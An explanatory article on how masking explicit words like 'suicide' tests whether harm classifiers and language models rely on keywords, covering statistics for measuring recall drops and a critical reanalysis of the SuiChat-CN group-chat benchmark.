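# Keyword dependence in language-model harm classifiers and what masking tests show

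## What is keyword dependence, and how does masking test for it?

A harm classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, or sorts it by level of risk. Online platforms, researchers and chatbot developers use these models to look for signs of suicide risk, hate speech or dangerous requests in far more text than people could read. Some classifiers work largely by spotting particular words. Keyword dependence is the extent to which a classifier's output depends on words that name the harm openly, such as "suicide", rather than on the rest of the text. To measure it with a masking test, researchers delete those words or replace them with a neutral token, leave the rest unchanged, and count how many harmful texts the classifier then misses.

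Three kinds of model are used to classify harmful text. A fine-tuned encoder is a fairly small language model, usually a relative of Google's BERT, that developers train further on labelled texts. A guard model screens a chatbot's prompts or replies. A prompted large language model follows a written instruction, either alone (zero-shot) or with a few labelled examples (few-shot), and answers with a label. Researchers can inspect the labelled dataset used to train an encoder, which makes it easier to trace the source of the patterns it learned. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that guard models also often rely on keywords that happen to correlate with the labels in their training data.

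An explicit cue is a word or phrase that names the harm openly. Implicit harm is expressed through context, hints or indirect wording instead. Either can occur without the other. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such conversations from Chinese group chats. In one, a member used the word "suicide" after losing a game, and psychologists rated that person as low risk. In the other, a member used only innocuous-looking expressions, but the psychologists rated that person as high risk because the surrounding messages kept returning to the meaninglessness of life.

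Research on abusive language usually separates explicit from implicit abuse with a word list. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) count an abusive post as explicit if it contains a listed slur or swear word and as implicit if it does not. They keep a separate category for harmless posts that contain a listed word. The rule is easy to apply, but they point out that it does not match what linguists mean by "implicit".

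### Recall, precision and their averages

Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. A classifier can buy one with the other: if it flags everything, its recall is perfect and its precision is poor. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is low whenever either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

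When there are several classes, researchers often report a macro-average, which is the mean of the per-class scores with each class weighted equally. It can differ greatly from accuracy. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) sorted 22,380 Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. Accuracy was about 93%, because about 85% of the posts were in the suicidal ideation class, which every encoder handled well. Macro-averaged F1 was only 0.80 to 0.84, because depression and schizophrenia were harder to classify and each counted as much as suicidal ideation, even though the schizophrenia class had only 75 posts.

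### Why words come to predict labels

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

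An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same coincidence. A rule about corners and a rule about shapes score the same on it, and their scores differ only on data where the coincidence no longer holds. For harm classifiers, the coincidence is that a harm and its name tend to appear together, and much of it comes from how researchers build their datasets.

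Offensive language makes up less than 3% of social media content, according to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), so a random sample would contain very few examples to learn from. Every social media dataset of hate or offensive language that the paper reviewed therefore used some method to find more examples, most often searching for keywords or for users who were likely to post hate. Suicide researchers do much the same. For the benchmark in *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024), they gathered Twitter posts with suicide-related keywords in the text or hashtags.

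Yin and Zubiaga matched a list of 1,830 slurs and swear words against three abuse datasets. In one of them, Founta, which has about 100,000 tweets, 83% of the tweets with a listed word were labeled abusive or offensive, compared with 8% of those without one. Their counts imply that a classifier that simply flagged every tweet with a listed word would have 82% recall and 83% precision on this dataset. A trained model with similar scores might have learned nothing beyond the list.

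Annotators add to the effect when they react to the word themselves. Founta's crowd workers began with only brief definitions of the labels. Crowd workers for another dataset, Davidson, had instructions not to judge by the words in isolation, and Yin and Zubiaga found a weaker link between word and label in that dataset. But nearly all of Davidson came from a search for slurs, and only 220 of its 24,783 posts lack a listed word, so a model has very little implicit abuse to learn from.

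In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied posts from a Dutch help forum for adolescents. They first retrieved the posts that users had tagged with suicide-related terms, then read them and found that 569 expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour and 138 did not. To get more negative examples, they drew 1,300 more posts at random from those that had neither the tags nor several related phrases. A rule that looked only for the tags would catch every positive case in this dataset, with a precision of 80%. Its only errors would be the 138 tagged but negative posts. Blum and colleagues scored their best model on those posts separately and got an F1 of 0.88, where the tag rule would have scored zero. The model had therefore learned more than the tags, but finding this out required testing it on posts that the tag rule gets wrong.

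Other datasets label posts by the forum where they appeared. This method selects for explicit cues even without a keyword search, because people go to a suicide forum when they are ready to speak openly. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) followed 500 users up to their first post on the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch. In 84% of cases, that post explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute crisis. In their earlier posts elsewhere, 87% of the same users had written nothing explicitly suicidal.

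The choice of negative examples can sharpen the contrast further. In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, Hasan and Saquer (2026) contrasted posts in which users of mental health forums disclosed their condition with posts from forums on politics, sports and bicycle touring. Models reached an F1 of up to 99.5% on this task. This is hardly surprising, since the first group of posts names psychiatric conditions and the second has little reason to. The score alone cannot show whether a model used anything besides those names.

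In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) directly tested whether the source of the labels matters, using simple stress classifiers on four English datasets of social media posts. Humans labelled two of the datasets, and the other two were labelled automatically from keywords, forum membership or self-reported diagnoses. When Hassan added short character sequences, which capture the words themselves, to features of writing style, macro-averaged F1 fell by 0.072 on the human labels and rose by 0.020 on the automatic ones. This suggests that attending to particular words helps a classifier match automatic labels but not human ones. The pattern held within Twitter alone, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were just four datasets and one permutation check fell short of significance (p = 0.09).

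### Two classifiers with the same recall

Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful texts, of which 80 contain a word that names the danger and 20 do not. Classifier A flags every text that contains such a word and no others. Classifier B uses the whole text and catches 64 of the 80 and 16 of the other 20.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 80 texts that name the danger | 80 | 64 |
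| Caught among the 20 texts that do not | 0 | 16 |
| Recall before masking | 80% | 80% |
| Recall after masking | 0% | about 80% |

A and B would rank equally on a leaderboard. With the keywords masked, A catches nothing, while B still catches about 80 if it relies on context. B's count may change slightly because even a classifier that uses context may treat the keyword as one piece of evidence among several.

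If we add 100 harmless texts, 30 of which contain the word (in a news report or a helpline advertisement, for example), A flags all 30. Its precision is 80 out of 110, or 73%, and its F1 is 76%. B's precision depends on how many of those 30 texts it flags, which its recall doesn't measure. Keyword dependence therefore causes two kinds of error, missed implicit harm and false alarms on harmless mentions, and a test that uses only harmful texts measures only the first.

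Macro-averaged recall can understate keyword dependence because it also counts the harmless texts. After masking, A flags nothing, so its recall on the harmful class falls from 80% to zero. But its 30 false alarms also disappear, so its recall on the harmless class, the share of harmless texts it does not flag, rises from 70% to 100%. The macro-average of the two falls by only 25 points, from 75% to 50%, even though A does nothing but match a word. A reader who saw only this average could think the dependence was mild.

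### The masking test step by step

A masking test starts with a word list, which determines what the test measures. Some researchers write the list by hand or use an existing lexicon. Others select words statistically, for instance by local mutual information, which measures how strongly a word is associated with a label. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract candidate expressions from real chats, then asked two psychology experts to remove the false ones. The resulting list has 3,508 entries, of which 1,366 are implicit (abbreviations, euphemisms, and homophones used as substitutes). Masking such a list removes both implicit and explicit cues, so a drop in recall cannot be attributed to the explicit cues alone.

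Boulila and colleagues masked words from two lists in their Reddit posts. The first list held the platform's jargon, such as "subreddit" and "throwaway", to check whether the models had learned to recognise the website. The second added the names of conditions and words derived from them. Using separate lists means a drop in performance under one of them points to a particular kind of shortcut.

The tester must then find the words in the texts. A search for "suicide" alone misses "suicidal", misspellings and words broken up with punctuation. Each miss leaves a cue in place, so the test understates the dependence. A search that is too broad removes text unrelated to the cue. For example, if it matches any string of letters containing "die", it also blanks out "diet" and "soldier". Matching whole words is harder in Chinese, which is written without spaces between them.

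Masking tests commonly delete the word or replace it with a neutral token or a category tag, and each option can affect the result. Deletion leaves no trace, but it can break the grammar or join two phrases that did not belong together. A neutral token preserves the shape of the sentence, but it leaves a visible gap, and a large language model may infer that somebody has hidden something sensitive. A category tag keeps more information. Hassan, who masked the whole vocabulary rather than a list of words, kept only the parts of speech in one condition, so a noun was still marked as a noun. A tag that names the harm would restore the cue that masking is meant to remove.

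Masking must be the only change between the two runs. An encoder must keep the same trained weights and the same threshold for flagging, and a prompted model must keep the same instruction, examples and settings. Retraining an encoder on masked text would instead test whether the remaining words contain enough information for some model to learn from. It is easy to choose the wrong baseline when a results table has several columns. Wang and colleagues masked the words in the few-shot condition, so the right baseline is the unmasked few-shot score. Qwen-Max's recall was 69.2% zero-shot, 73.9% few-shot and 73.6% few-shot with the words masked. Masking therefore lowered recall by 0.3 points, but a comparison with the zero-shot score would wrongly show a rise of 4.4 points.

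Finally, researchers run the classifier on the same texts twice, once as written and once masked, and score both sets of predictions against the original labels. Keeping the labels assumes that a harmful text is still harmful without its keyword, which researchers can check by asking people to label the masked versions. It also helps to report the score on the keyword-free subset, the test texts that never contained a listed word. Boulila and colleagues reported this score for posts that didn't name a condition. If a classifier does clearly worse on masked texts than on the keyword-free subset, masking may have done more than remove the keyword, such as damage the sentence, though the two sets of texts may also differ in other ways.

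### Measuring the drop

Take the n harmful texts in the test set. Let b be the number that the classifier catches as written and misses when masked, and c the number that it misses as written and catches when masked. Then:

recall drop = (b − c) / n

share of changed verdicts = (b + c) / n

The second figure, the share of verdicts that change, is worth reporting because gains can cancel losses in recall. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful texts, masking makes a classifier miss 10 it had caught and catch 10 it had missed. The recall drop is zero, but 20 verdicts have changed, so the classifier is sensitive to the masked words or to the editing itself. Researchers can also compute this share for harmless texts, where it includes false alarms that depended on the masked word.

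The recall drop also depends on how common the listed words are. Let k be the share of harmful texts that contain one. Among those texts, recall is r before masking and r′ after it. Among the rest, recall is q both times, because masking has left them untouched. So:

recall before masking = k × r + (1 − k) × q

recall after masking = k × r′ + (1 − k) × q

recall drop = k × (r − r′)

The overall drop equals the share of harmful texts that contain a listed word, multiplied by the drop among those texts. For classifier A, this gives 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8, the 80 points in the table.

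Recall drops from different datasets are therefore comparable only after dividing by k. Yin and Zubiaga found a listed word in 32% of the abusive or offensive posts in AbuseEval, 82% of those in Founta and nearly 100% of those in Davidson. If masking made a classifier stop detecting half of all texts with a listed word, its recall would drop by 16 points on AbuseEval, 41 on Founta and about 50 on Davidson, even though its keyword dependence was the same on all three. In Wang and colleagues' group chats, k is close to 1 by design, because they built the texts around messages selected with the same lexicon that supplied the words to mask.

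The identity holds for the recall of a single class. For macro-averaged recall, researchers must apply it to each class separately, and it does not hold for F1, which also depends on precision. It also assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same text. Large language models often give different answers unless researchers switch off random sampling, and small variations can remain even then. Running the unmasked texts twice shows how many verdicts change even when the text does not.

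### Why the comparison has to be paired

Suppose recall on 100 harmful texts falls from 80% to 70% after masking. Because the classifier judges the same 100 texts both times, the significance of the drop depends on how the individual verdicts changed. A test for two independent samples would treat the masked texts as 100 new ones and give a p-value of about 0.10, which might lead a researcher to dismiss the drop as chance.

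If the classifier lost 10 texts and gained none, chance is a poor explanation. If masking had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 10 going the same way would be 0.002. If the classifier lost 25 texts and gained 15, the drop is again 10 points and the unpaired test cannot distinguish this case from the first, but the changes go both ways and the paired test's p-value is about 0.15.

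This is the reasoning behind McNemar's test, which ignores every text whose verdict stayed correct or stayed wrong and compares b with c. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over a test for the difference between two proportions. With enough changed verdicts the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and with fewer than 25, a common cutoff, researchers use the exact coin-toss calculation.

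McNemar's test works on verdicts that are right or wrong, so it does not apply to F1 or a macro-average. Researchers use a paired bootstrap for those scores. They draw texts at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, keeping each text's two verdicts together. They compute the difference in score, repeat the process a thousand times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. If that range excludes zero, the drop is unlikely to be due to which texts happened to be in the test set.

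The two methods can disagree because they weigh the texts differently. When Boulila and colleagues compared 66 pairs of combined and single encoders, McNemar's test found a significant difference in 48 pairs, but the bootstrap on macro-averaged F1 found one in only 18. The large suicidal ideation class had the most influence on McNemar's test, while the three small classes had the most influence on the bootstrap. A masking test has the same problem when the dataset's high-risk classes are rare, and those classes may matter most.

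Small test sets are another difficulty because they can reveal only large differences, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows for comparisons between classifiers in general. When Hassan's study reduced texts to parts of speech, the classifier based on writing style lost 0.006 in macro-averaged F1 on 715 Reddit posts, with a 95% range from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.023. On 2,863 tweets it lost 0.034, a significant drop. The Reddit result is compatible with no dependence on the words, but also with a loss slightly larger than the one on Twitter.

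## What happened when suicide-related words were masked in group chats?

Most datasets for detecting suicide risk consist of standalone posts, each written by one person. Wang and colleagues built SuiChat-CN to cover group chats, where messages are short, several people talk at once, and the evidence about one person may be spread over many messages. They tested more than 40 language models on these chats, with the suicide-related words left in and with them masked, and concluded that many models rely on those words. Their full results support a weaker version of this conclusion. Masking lowered recall in three quarters of the models, but the median change was only about 2 points, and the test's design makes such a small drop hard to interpret.

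### The conversations and their labels

The conversations come from 20 public Chinese-language Telegram groups. Wang and colleagues searched the groups for the expressions in their lexicon, which they call signal words, and collected the messages before and after each match. This produced 13,312 segments from 1,406 users, with 258,228 messages in total, or about 19 per segment.

Every segment has one of six labels, which describes the person who posted the signal word, not the whole group. The counts below are for 7,148 conversations on which a panel of 17 language models agreed.

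| Label | What the person wrote | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that suggests depression, suicide or incitement | 2,667 |
| 1 | Depressed or hopeless statements, but no suicidal thoughts | 307 |
| 2 | Suicidal thoughts, but no method or plan | 937 |
| 3 | A specific method or plan, but no steps towards carrying it out | 1,784 |
| 4 | A past or current attempt, or concrete preparations for one | 410 |
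| 5 | Encouragement of another person's suicide, or abuse to that effect | 1,043 |

When several labels fit, the instructions give priority to 4, then 3, 2, 1, 5 and 0. Label 0 is the largest class because the signal words also appear in idioms, song lyrics and gaming slang.

### The four test conditions

Each model classified the segments under four conditions. In the zero-shot and few-shot conditions, it saw the whole conversation. The other two conditions kept the few-shot examples, but one masked the signal words and the other left out the surrounding messages, so that the model had to judge an isolated message.

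The full results cover 44 models. The newest include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) announced on April 24, 2026. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were available by then, since Willison (2026) compared their sizes with those of the new models in *DeepSeek V4* that day. Wang and colleagues posted their paper on May 28, so the results cover no model released since the spring.

Wang and colleagues concluded that removing either the keywords or the context "universally degrades model performance", and that removing the context does more damage. They also concluded that only a few models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are robust to masking. Many lose recall, which the researchers take as a sign that these models rely on explicit surface cues.

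### What the full results show

Recall fell in 33 of the 44 models and rose in 11, compared with the unmasked few-shot scores, which are the right baseline for this test. Across all 44 models, recall fell by a median of 2.05 points and a mean of 2.6. Nine models lost more than 5 points. The table gives the recall of seven models, including those with the largest fall and the largest rise.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot, words masked | Few-shot, no context |
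|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 75.1 | 71.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 80.0 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 77.6 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0 | 63.8 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
| Ring-flash-2.0 | 69.4 | 76.9 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
| Gemma2 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 33.2 | 42.0 |

Gemma2's recall fell by 21.5 points, more than twice the next largest loss, which was 9.9 points for Ring-flash-2.0. Three models lost less than a point and 11 gained, so about a third of the models kept their recall.

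Precision fell in 42 of the 44 models, by a median of nearly 3 points. Those 42 include all 11 models whose recall rose. Masking therefore seems to have affected almost every model, though it did not always make them miss more cases. F1 fell in 34 models.

The measured effect of masking depends on whether the baseline is the zero-shot or the few-shot score. Kimi-K2 had a recall of 80.0% zero-shot, 72.9% few-shot and 74.6% with the words masked. Masking therefore appears to lower its recall by 5.4 points from the zero-shot score, but raises it by 1.7 points from the few-shot score. The drop came from adding examples rather than from masking words. With the zero-shot baseline, recall falls in 23 of the 44 models, rises in 20 and stays the same in one, which would suggest that masking has no consistent effect. For 14 models, the direction of change differs between the two baselines.

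There is a further reason to distrust the zero-shot column: two of its rows are arithmetically impossible if the test had equal numbers of segments in each class. Suppose that class i has recall rᵢ and receives a share sᵢ of all the model's predictions. With six equal classes, its precision is rᵢ / 6sᵢ. For given recalls, the average precision is lowest when the shares are proportional to √rᵢ, and then

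lowest possible macro-averaged precision = (mean of √rᵢ)²

Since √r is never smaller than r for values between 0 and 1, macro-averaged precision cannot be lower than the square of macro-averaged recall. But the zero-shot precision of gemma-3-27b-it is 51.9%, below the 54.6% obtained by squaring its recall of 73.9%. For gemma-2-9b-it, precision is 45.2% and the square of recall is 46.8%. Either these scores come from a test set with a different mix of classes or they contain an error. The few-shot and masked scores are within the limit, so comparing those two columns is safer.

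### Was losing the context worse?

Without the surrounding messages, recall fell in 35 of the 44 models and rose in nine, with a median loss of 2.4 points. This was only slightly worse than masking the words. Recall was lower without context than with masking in 27 models and higher in 17, a split that would not be unusual by chance (p = 0.17). The difference is clearer in F1, where the median loss was 3.4 points without context and about 2 with the words masked. Wang and colleagues cite F1 for their claim that context matters more, and the F1 scores support it, but the recall results are close.

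Masking takes out a few words, while removing the context takes out about 18 of every 19 messages in an average segment. Surprisingly, removing the context reduced performance only slightly. For most of the models, the message with the signal word apparently contained nearly everything they used to choose a label. Qwen3-32B's recall even rose from 63.8% to 72.6% without the other messages.

Another experiment in the paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wang and colleagues showed eight models the first 30% of each conversation, then 50%, 70%, 90% and all of it. Average accuracy was 31 points higher on the full conversations than on the shortest versions. For label 4, which covers attempts, the models were right about 27% to 52% of the time on the shortest versions. They infer that evidence of high risk often comes late in a conversation.

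This may be true, but the way the segments were built could also explain the improvement. Each segment extends in both directions from a signal word, so the message the model has to judge is often near the middle, and keeping only the first 30% of the conversation often removes it. A model that relied entirely on the signal word would also improve as it received more of the conversation, because the word would be included more often. The experiment also used the 100 conversations per class that earlier models had most often classified correctly, so its accuracy of up to 92% on full conversations is higher than we would expect on ordinary ones.

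### How much of the change could be chance?

The results table gives single scores without margins of error, but a rough margin is easy to estimate. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an average score p on n independent questions as

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the test had 200 segments in each of six classes, macro-averaged recall would be the share of the 1,200 segments that the model labelled correctly. At 70% recall, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.6 points either way.

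Whether a change in a model's score stands out from chance depends on the standard error of the difference between its two scores on the same segments. Wang and colleagues did not publish how many individual verdicts changed, so this standard error can't be calculated exactly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. If this also holds for masking, a single model's score must change by more than about 2.6 points to stand out from chance. Fifteen of the falls and one rise, that of GLM-5.1, exceed this threshold. Chance alone would produce about two such changes among 44 models.

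So the effect is real for some models, but we can't tell whether it is real for any one model with the median drop of 2 points. The rule of thumb may be too strict here. On 1,200 segments, it in effect assumes that about 250 verdicts changed, and masking a few words in a long conversation may change fewer. If only 100 had changed, a drop of 1.6 points would be enough to show a real effect.

The bigger problem is that the size of the test is unclear. Wang and colleagues refer to 1,200 few-shot items in one appendix and describe a balanced validation set of 4,619 conversations in another, which compares jargon with literal terms. In a third, they count 205 errors by a Gemma model in a single class, which is impossible if each class had 200 segments. With 4,619 conversations, the standard error would be 0.7 points instead of 1.3, and 27 falls and seven rises would stand out from sampling error.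 But the smaller test size seems more likely for each model, because the jargon analysis includes only about 12,000 predictions. Running 22 models on the 2,923 conversations it used, out of the 4,619, should have produced about 64,000.

Both estimates assume that the segments are independent. However, the segments come from 20 groups, with more than nine per user on average, so some probably resemble each other. Miller found that accounting for clusters of related items made the standard error up to three times as large on established language-model tests. Wang and colleagues do not state how the test segments were spread over users and groups, so the size of the correction here is unknown.

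The split of 33 falls to 11 rises suggests that masking usually does some harm, but the 44 models provide much less evidence than 44 independent trials would. If masking had no effect and each model were an independent trial, such a split would be very unlikely (p = 0.001). However, all the models read the same segments with the same words masked, and language models tend to go wrong in the same places. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

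### A signal word in every segment

Wang and colleagues used signal words to find every segment, so the presence of one is almost no help in predicting the label. A classifier that only checked for a listed word would give every segment the same label. It would be right on just one of the six classes, for a macro-averaged recall of 16.7%. Most of the models scored between 60% and 77% in the few-shot condition, so they must have used more than the presence of a listed word.

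The results for harmless segments confirm this. Wang and colleagues published few-shot accuracy by class for 22 models. On label 0, which covers segments that contain a signal word but no sign of risk, 21 of the 22 models were right at least 72% of the time. The exception was a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was right only 34% of the time. A model that flagged every signal word as a risk would have scored zero.

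Suicide-related words still caused false alarms. Wang and colleagues examined 469 errors by a Gemma model and found that 205 came from a class they call "Indicator", apparently their name for the harmless segments. The model labelled 76 of these as suicidal thoughts and 58 as depression. In many of them, people used suicide-related words to joke or vent frustration but showed no real intent.

Masking in SuiChat-CN can show how much the models use which signal word a message contains. For example, a term for a method makes label 3 more likely, and an insult makes label 5 more likely. In an ordinary stream of messages, few would contain a signal word, so the presence of one would be informative. A model could depend on presence there and still lose little recall when the words are masked in SuiChat-CN, because presence never separates one class from another in this dataset. The small median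 drop is therefore weak evidence that the same models would do well without the words on a real platform.

The score also doesn't show how recall changed on the harmful segments, because it is a macro-average that includes the harmless class (label 0). If recall fell by 5 points in each of the five other classes and rose by 10 points for label 0, the average would fall by 2.5 points, close to what the median model lost.

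A loss of recall also doesn't necessarily mean that the model overlooked the danger. If masking changes a model's answer from "attempt" to "plan", the average counts this as a miss, just as if the model had answered "no risk". The two errors could have very different consequences on a platform, since a moderator might still see the messages labelled "plan". The two classes were already hard to tell apart before masking. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 92% of segments about plans or methods but only 45% of those about attempts. Wang and colleagues published scores by class only for unmasked text, so readers can't tell from them which kind of error became more common after masking.

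After masking, Gemma2's recall fell from 54.7% to 33.2%, but its precision rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.3%. This can happen when a model puts most segments into one class and uses the others rarely but accurately. The figures don't show which class that might have been. If it was "no risk", Gemma2 had been relying on the words to recognise danger. If it was one of the risk levels, the model may have kept flagging risk but lost the ability to judge how serious it was.

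### Language models as annotators

The labels come from both people and language models. Wang and colleagues describe a platform where annotators labelled conversations independently and experts settled disagreements. To label at scale, they also asked 17 language models to vote on 11,189 conversations. They accepted a label if at least two thirds of the models that answered agreed on it, which happened in 64% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which they single out as robust, answered only 35% of the items when it served as an annotator.

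Wang and colleagues describe the accepted conversations as their source of training data, and write that they excluded conversations without a consensus from both training and evaluation. So even if people checked every test label, the models' vote had probably already removed many of the hardest cases, such as sarcastic attacks that resemble real incitement. The words and the context are likely to conflict in those cases, so a model that depends on words would be most likely to make mistakes on them.

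Seven of the 17 voting models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or derive from it, so the vote is a weaker safeguard than you would expect from its size. Wang and colleagues argue that the consensus is unlikely to inherit the blind spots of a single model family because it draws on several. They also report that removing any one model would change at most 0.6% of the labels, but removing one model at a time cannot expose an error that most of them share.

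Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such sharing matters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k voters with an average error correlation of φ, the equivalent number of independent votes is

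k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

which gives about 2.2 for Kohli's nine models. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. If the voters in SuiChat-CN had the same error correlation, 17 of them would be worth about 2.3 independent votes. Suicide risk in Chinese chats is a different task, so the true figure may well differ, but adding more models of the same kind would not raise it much.

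This matters for masking because the models voted on the original text, with the signal words in place. If someone makes a dark joke and most of the voting models label it a suicidal thought because of a word it contains, that error becomes the official label. A tested model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. With the word masked, the model may correctly classify the person as not at risk, but this counts as lost recall. The drop in recall would still show that the model depends on the word, but not that it now misses someone in danger.

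Eleven of the 17 voters are also among the 44 models tested. Kim and colleagues showed that when one model's answers are used as the correct ones, less accurate models can score too high, especially if they are from the same company as the judge. SuiChat-CN may show a slight version of this effect. Recall was more than 3 points higher in the zero-shot condition than in the few-shot condition for seven of the 11 voters, but for only three of the 33 models that did not vote. The annotation prompt, like the zero-shot prompt, contains no labelled examples, so the voters may have scored well in the zero-shot condition because the labels partly reflected their own earlier answers. Different test sets could also explain the gap, since both of the Gemma models with impossible zero-shot scores were voters. Either explanation is another reason not to use the zero-shot scores as a baseline.

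### What replaced the masked words?

Wang and colleagues do not state whether they deleted the signal words or replaced them with something else. This leaves open more than the usual questions about masking, because SuiChat-CN also uses the signal word to identify whom to rate. The annotation prompt tells the model to find the message with a tag marking the signal word and rate the person who posted it. The stored conversations also contain keyword tags, which Wang and colleagues counted to analyze jargon. They do not state whether they kept these tags when they masked the words.

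If the tags remained, the input still showed which message had contained a suicide-related expression and who had written it. Only the expression itself would be missing, so the test would understate how much the models depend on signal words.

If the tags disappeared along with the words, the models were no longer told whom to rate. In a chat with several speakers, a model might interpret every message correctly and still rate the wrong person, which would lower its recall for a reason unrelated to keyword dependence. The small median drop fits the first possibility better, since not identifying the person would probably have lowered most models' scores by more than 2 points. The published results don't show which possibility is correct. A cleaner test would remove the tags from every condition and name the person to be rated in each, so that only the words differed.

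## Is recall lost because the word is gone or because the text is damaged?

Masking a word removes the information it gave the classifier. It also damages the text by leaving a gap or an odd token that was rare or absent in the classifier's training data. Either change can cause errors, so a drop in recall does not by itself prove keyword dependence. Experiments with images and ordinary text show that the damage can be severe when much of the input is missing, but masking tests for harm classifiers usually remove far less. In an experiment on mental-health posts that compared masking chosen words with masking the same number of random words, the choice of words mattered much more than the damage.

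### The objection and a reply to it

The objection comes from research on image classifiers. Researchers had been testing which parts of a picture matter to a classifier by blanking parts out and measuring the loss of accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a partly blank picture differs from everything in the training set, so accuracy might fall because the missing parts were informative or only because the picture is unfamiliar.

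They tested this with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that was right on 76.7% of intact photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on pictures altered in the same way, and accuracy on such pictures rose to 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, so the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted this method, known as remove-and-retrain, to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, using the drop in performance from masking random words as the comparison.

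Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that masked inputs are unfamiliar but argue that the cause of a drop is still clear for any particular trained model. The researcher replaced some words, and this changed the prediction. They also argue that a model whose training included masked text would be a different model.

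An artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues shows how both sides can be right. Only four of its 16 features were informative about the label. A linear model quickly lost accuracy when the researchers removed the other 12, but retrained models lost none until the researchers began removing the informative four. In the formula for the data, all 16 features contain the same random disturbance in different proportions, which suggests that the original model could use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. It depended on those 12 even though they revealed nothing about the label by themselves. A retrained model could make the same correction using the four informative features alone.

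### What a fixed model uses and what the text still holds

Masking at test time therefore shows what a fixed model uses, while retraining on masked text shows what information remains in the text. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran both tests on two encoders that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives their accuracy with and without nouns.

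| Training text | Test text | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| Intact | No nouns | 72.8% | 70.2% |
| No nouns | No nouns | 77.7% | 73.3% |

RoBERTa lost 15 points when nouns were removed only at test time, and retraining recovered about a third of the loss. BERT recovered a little less than a quarter. The recovered part may reflect more than damage to the text, because a retrained model may also have learned to use words that the original did not. The remaining loss may therefore understate the original's dependence on nouns. The same can happen when two words in a text indicate the same label, because removing one does not lower a retrained model's score, even if the original relied on that word alone.

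A platform that wants to know what its current classifier would miss needs the test-time result. Retraining is more useful for judging a dataset, because it can show whether the labels are predictable without the keywords.

Prompted language models have no easy equivalent of retraining, and putting damaged examples in the prompt did not improve the accuracy of two OLMo 3 models on damaged text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave the models five labelled examples, either intact or without nouns, and then tested them on sentences without nouns. On the task in the table, the larger model kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy with either kind of example, and the smaller one kept 67%.

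Hase and colleagues have a different objection to test-time masking. If a model's task training included no mask tokens, that training did not determine how the model should react to one. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, and the model's output then depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. Two harm classifiers trained with different seeds could likewise agree on every intact text and still lose different amounts of recall under masking. Comparing such classifiers would show how large this effect is.

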